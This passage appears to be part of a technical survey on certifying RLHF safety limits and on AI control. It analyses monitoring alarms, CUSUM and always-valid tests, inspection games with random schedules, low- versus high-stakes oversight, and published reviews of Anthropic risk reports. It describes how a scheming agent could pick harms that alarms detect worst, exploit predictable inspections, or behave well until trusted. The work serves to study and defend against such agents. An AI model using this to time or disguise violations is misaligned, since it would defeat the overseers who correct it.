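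average cost + t · s/√m,

where s is the standard deviation of the measured costs and t depends on the chosen confidence. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

In 30 trials at 90% confidence, the algorithm never returned a model whose average cost broke the limit. Zero failures in 30 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, so the result is consistent with the guaranteed maximum of 10% but doesn't show that the rate is much lower. In single runs at each of five limits from 0 down to −12, Safe RLHF missed the two strictest limits and the new method met all five.

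The test certifies an average, so harmless responses can still offset harmful ones. If the policy with nine responses in ten at −1 and one at +8 is tested on 4,000 prompts, the margin at 90% confidence is about 0.055, and the policy passes about 86% of the time. More test data would make it pass more often, because its true average is below 0. The same procedure could instead certify the share of responses with positive cost. If none of 4,000 test responses had a positive cost, that share would be below about 0.075% with 95% confidence.

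Either certificate is only as reliable as the cost model. Chittepu and colleagues train theirs on comparisons alone, without safety labels, so the training data don't tie a cost of 0 to the boundary between safe and unsafe. Tests can also miss rare catastrophes. If one response in 100,000 is catastrophic, a test with 4,000 responses will include no catastrophic responses about 96% of the time.

### Limits applied while the model answers

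Because retraining takes a lot of compute, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, apply Safe RLHF's limit without changing the model. They sample responses to a small set of prompts and search for the λ at which the average cost just meets the limit. The search is easy because the average cost under the corresponding ideal policy never rises as λ increases. For each new prompt, the system samples several answers and uses the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost.

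This λ has a clear meaning only for complete answers. To apply the limit exactly at each token, the system would have to consider every possible continuation, so token-by-token versions are heuristics. In the experiments, one such version used a reward model trained on complete answers to score unfinished ones, and its answers were less helpful than those of the model without safety training. A version that predicted the final score from the unfinished answer worked better. Of the methods without retraining, choosing among complete answers worked best overall, but Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and safety.

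GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the selected answers barely changed with λ. The paper attributes this to GPT-4o-mini mixing helpfulness and harmlessness together. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated reward and cost models. Another possible explanation is that λ changed the measured costs more than it changed the actual harm.

This λ and the pre-release test depend on future prompts resembling the ones used to set them. Suppose safe prompts have an average cost of −1 and dangerous ones an average of +8. The overall average stays below 0 only while dangerous prompts make up less than a ninth of all prompts, and at 20% it is 0.8. People who want harmful answers can change the mix on purpose, because they choose their own prompts and can try again after a refusal. A limit on the average suits harms that come from ordinary use, where the mix of prompts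 is fairly stable. When users look for prompts on which the model fails, the developer needs a limit on each response and a cost model that is accurate on those prompts.

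## Overseeing an agent that may be working against its overseer

A language model may itself be an opponent, in addition to the users who look for its weak points. AI control means measures meant to keep a system safe even if it is working against its overseers. Here the overseer is uncertain about the agent, and much of the evidence is a record of the agent's actions. The overseer can judge that record one action at a time, one task at a time or as a whole.

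### Each item, each batch or the whole run

Factories face the same choice when they check for faults. Suppose a factory scores every part, and a high score suggests a fault. While the machine making the parts works properly, the scores average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. For an AI agent, the score might be an estimate of how suspicious an action looks.

An inspector checks 100 items in ten batches of ten and can set three kinds of alarm, each with a threshold three standard deviations above 0. The first sounds if any item scores above 3, the second if any batch totals more than 9.5, and the third if all 100 items total more than 30. The table shows how often each alarm sounds.

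| What happens | Alarm on single items | Alarm on batches | Alarm on the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is wrong | 13% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Every score rises by 0.5 | 46% | 56% | 98% |
| All ten scores in one batch rise by 2 | 84% | Over 99.9% | 16% |
| One score rises by 6 | 99.9% | 15% | Under 1% |

Each alarm works best on faults that last about as long as the period it covers. A steady rise of 0.5 per item is hard to see in any one item, but it adds 50 to the total, five times the total's standard deviation. A single jump of 6 is obvious when items are checked individually, but it is within the ordinary variation of the total.

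The alarm on single items also has the most false alarms, because any of the 100 items can set it off. To lower the alarm's overall false-alarm rate to 0.1%, the inspector has to divide that 0.1% among the items, as planners divide a collision risk across steps. This raises the threshold from 3 to 4.2. The alarm then still catches the single jump 96% of the time, but catches the steady rise only 1% of the time.

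The inspector can use the alarms at all three levels together. With the stricter threshold for single items, their combined false-alarm rate is at most about 1.6%, and together they catch each of the three faults in the table at least 96% of the time. Unlike a worn machine, however, an agent that knows the alarms might choose whatever they detect worst, so an overseer should judge a set of alarms by the harmful pattern it is least likely to catch.

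### Testing while the record grows

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, lists three aims for an inspector: to deter violations, to maximize the chance of detecting any that occur, and to detect them as soon as possible. The last two conflict here. The whole-run alarm is best at detecting a small steady rise, but it can't sound before item 100, when the harm may already be done.

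If the inspector checks the running total after every item and sounds the alarm whenever it is three standard deviations too high, then in an endless run a false alarm is certain to happen eventually, because every check is another chance for one. Statisticians have developed sequential tests to avoid this problem.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running score S. After each new item x, it updates the score to

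S_new = max(0, S_old + x − 0.5),

and it sounds the alarm when S exceeds 5. (The inspector can choose other values for 0.5 and 5.) Four items in a row that each score 2 raise S to 1.5, 3, 4.5 and then 6, which sets off the alarm although none of them is above 3.

CUSUM raises a false alarm about once every 940 items, compared with once every 740 for the alarm on single items above 3. After a steady rise of 0.5, CUSUM takes an average of about 38 items to respond, while the single-item alarm takes about 161. But CUSUM is less reliable for sudden faults, and may catch a jump of 6 immediately only 69% of the time.

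A false-alarm rate per item still means that false alarms keep coming. An always-valid test instead limits the probability of ever having one. For a possible rise of 0.5, the inspector calculates

L = exp(0.5 · T − 0.125 · t),

where T is the total score of the t items so far. L is the likelihood of the scores if they have risen by 0.5, divided by their likelihood if nothing is wrong. When nothing is wrong, the expected value of L is always 1, and the probability that L ever reaches 1,000 is at most 0.1%, however long the inspector continues. If the rise is there from the start, L reaches 1,000 after about 58 items on average, and by item 100 in about 91% of runs. The single test at item 100 catches 98%, so being free to stop at any time costs some power.

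This test is slow to detect bad behaviour that starts later. During 400 clean items, L falls so far that a rise of 0.5 then takes about another 455 items to set off the alarm. Early good behaviour offsets later bad behaviour, much as errors cancel between episodes in constrained MDPs. CUSUM's score can't fall below zero, so it still needs only about 38 items. An overseer who worries that an agent will behave well until people trust it should prefer CUSUM and accept some false alarms.

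### Few inspections over many periods

These tests need a score for every item. If a reliable check takes hours of an expert's time, the overseer can check only a few actions and has to decide which. Game theorists have studied this problem since the arms control debates of the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents it as an extension of statistical testing, which is necessary because the party under inspection can influence the data.

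*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyzes a game with n periods and only m inspections. In each period, the inspector decides whether to inspect and, at the same time, the inspectee decides whether to break the rules. An inspection always catches a violation committed in the same period, and the game then ends. A violation in a period without an inspection succeeds, and the inspector doesn't find out about it. The inspectee knows how many inspections have taken place so far.

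Suppose there are ten periods and two inspections. If the inspector follows a fixed timetable that the inspectee knows, the inspectee can violate in the eight uninspected periods without being caught. If the inspector picks the two periods at random, an inspectee who violates in every period commits 2.7 violations on average before an inspection ends the game. When detection carries no penalty beyond ending the game and all violations are equally valuable, no other schedule gives the inspector a better guarantee.

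The inspectee has to be unpredictable too. If the inspector knew when the next violation would come, that would be the time to inspect, so in equilibrium both sides randomize. If detection also costs the inspectee b times the reward for a successful violation, the probability of inspecting in the current period is

p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m), where s(n, m) = Σ_{i=0}^{m} C(n, i) · b^{m−i}

and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. With three periods, one inspection and b = 1, the inspector inspects in period one with probability 1/4. If that doesn't happen, the probability is 1/3 in period two, and otherwise the inspection takes place in period three. The overall probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

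The formula depends only on the periods and inspections left and the penalty b, not on how many violations have already succeeded, so the inspector loses nothing by not knowing that number. This helps an overseer who can't tell what happened in unchecked actions. But the inspector must keep its random choices secret until the inspectee has acted. Otherwise the inspectee can again get away with eight violations, just as tossing a coin has no benefit if the worst case is chosen after the toss.

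Von Stengel also lets the value of violations vary. His example is the theft of nuclear material, where the largest reward comes when the thief has enough for a bomb. With ten periods, two inspections and no penalty for getting caught except that the game ends, a thief who needs one theft succeeds 80% of the time, one who needs three succeeds 47% of the time, and one who needs six succeeds 13% of the time. A few random inspections are therefore a reasonable defence against harm that takes many steps, but a poor one when a single step is enough.

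Inspections can also deter violations. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector can commit publicly to the random schedule, and both sides would rather avoid a detected violation, the inspectee obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. Once none remain, it can break the rules without being caught. The result also assumes that the inspectee dislikes the penalty and responds to it, which an overseer can't take for granted with an AI system whose goals are unknown.

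### Low stakes and high stakes

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes low-stakes settings from high-stakes ones. In a low-stakes setting, a small number of decisions can't make much difference, so only average behaviour over a long period matters. In a high-stakes setting, one or a few decisions can be catastrophic. An AI system that can quickly take control of resources, or corrupt its own training, is in a high-stakes setting.

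Christiano's formal version asks how much one decision can change the expected outcome if all later decisions are good. Let ρ be the largest such difference, and let k be the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on what it has just done. The aim is for the total loss over T decisions, compared with a system that always acts as intended, to be at most on the order of

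ρ · k · √T.

Suppose ρ = 1 and k = 10. Leaving out constants, the bound is 1,000 for 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision. For a million decisions it is 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. The developers don't have to anticipate every difficult situation, because they can correct the system after it makes mistakes, and the mistakes in the meantime do little harm. If one decision can cause a loss of a million, the same formula gives a bound too large to be useful.

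The bound has been proved only for convex training problems, in which gradual improvement can't get stuck at a merely local optimum. Training neural networks isn't a convex problem, and Christiano gives only informal reasons for expecting a similar result there. He also assumes that the developers have a good objective, meaning that they can tell which decisions were bad.

That assumption matters because many small decisions can add up to disaster. Christiano raises this objection himself. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps, and says things could still go badly wrong if people don't understand the steps. His definition makes the total loss equal to the sum of the losses from the separate decisions, so if no decision can add more than 1 to the loss, a loss of 1,000 takes at least 1,000 bad decisions. This gives the overseers time,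 but they can use it only if they notice what is happening.

Suppose overseers review a random 2% of an agent's actions. A single catastrophic action escapes review 98% of the time. If the harm takes 200 bad actions and reviewers recognize every bad action they see, the chance that all 200 go undetected is only 1.8%. If reviewers recognize just one in 20 of the bad actions they see, that chance rises to 82%. Raising the recognition rate to one in two lowers it to 13% with no extra reviews, so understanding the actions better helps more than reviewing more of them.

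The stakes can also change as the agent works. In the earlier example of a machine with ten safety checks, switching off one check does little harm if someone soon switches it back on. Once nine are off, the decision about the tenth is high-stakes. A monitor that treats every action alike will miss this, so the alarm threshold should depend on both the action and the state that earlier actions have produced.

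### What public risk reviews say about monitoring

AI developers have begun to publish arguments that a whole deployment is safe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged that Anthropic's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of actions that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. This claim is about the policy, and a clean record of single actions supports it only weakly.

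Suppose reviewers check three million randomly chosen actions and find no catastrophic ones. If they would have recognized any catastrophic action they saw, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in a million. Over a billion future actions, that allows up to about 1,000 catastrophes. If they would have recognized only half, both limits double. The calculation also assumes that future actions resemble past ones, which would be false for an agent that is waiting for a better opportunity. A developer therefore needs other evidence, for example about what the model can do and what it is trying to do.

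Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines several such arguments. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment (harmful goals or behaviour that the developer didn't intend) is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from other kinds of severe misalignment. It considers reversible threats, irreversible threats and deliberately poor work spread over many tasks separately. Separating reversible from irreversible threats makes sense because overseers can find and repair reversible harm afterwards, but have to stop irreversible harm before it happens. For misalignment that is pervasive and unknown, the report calls successful mitigation only "somewhat likely".

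METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, assessed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not the proven reliability of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

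So monitoring provided only a small part of the support for the deployment-level claim. An argument from limited capability also stops applying once a more capable model arrives, even if the monitoring record is unchanged. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

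METR had more access when it examined the separate risk that AI systems might automate research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion in its February 2026 report that this risk was very low. For the August report, Anthropic gave METR a private version and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

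Those two findings are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. As with a CUSUM alarm, allowing some false alarms shortens the delay in detection, but this is worthwhile only if the developer acts on the warning. If nobody can tell for months whether a model has crossed the threshold, much of the time the warning was meant to provide is lost.
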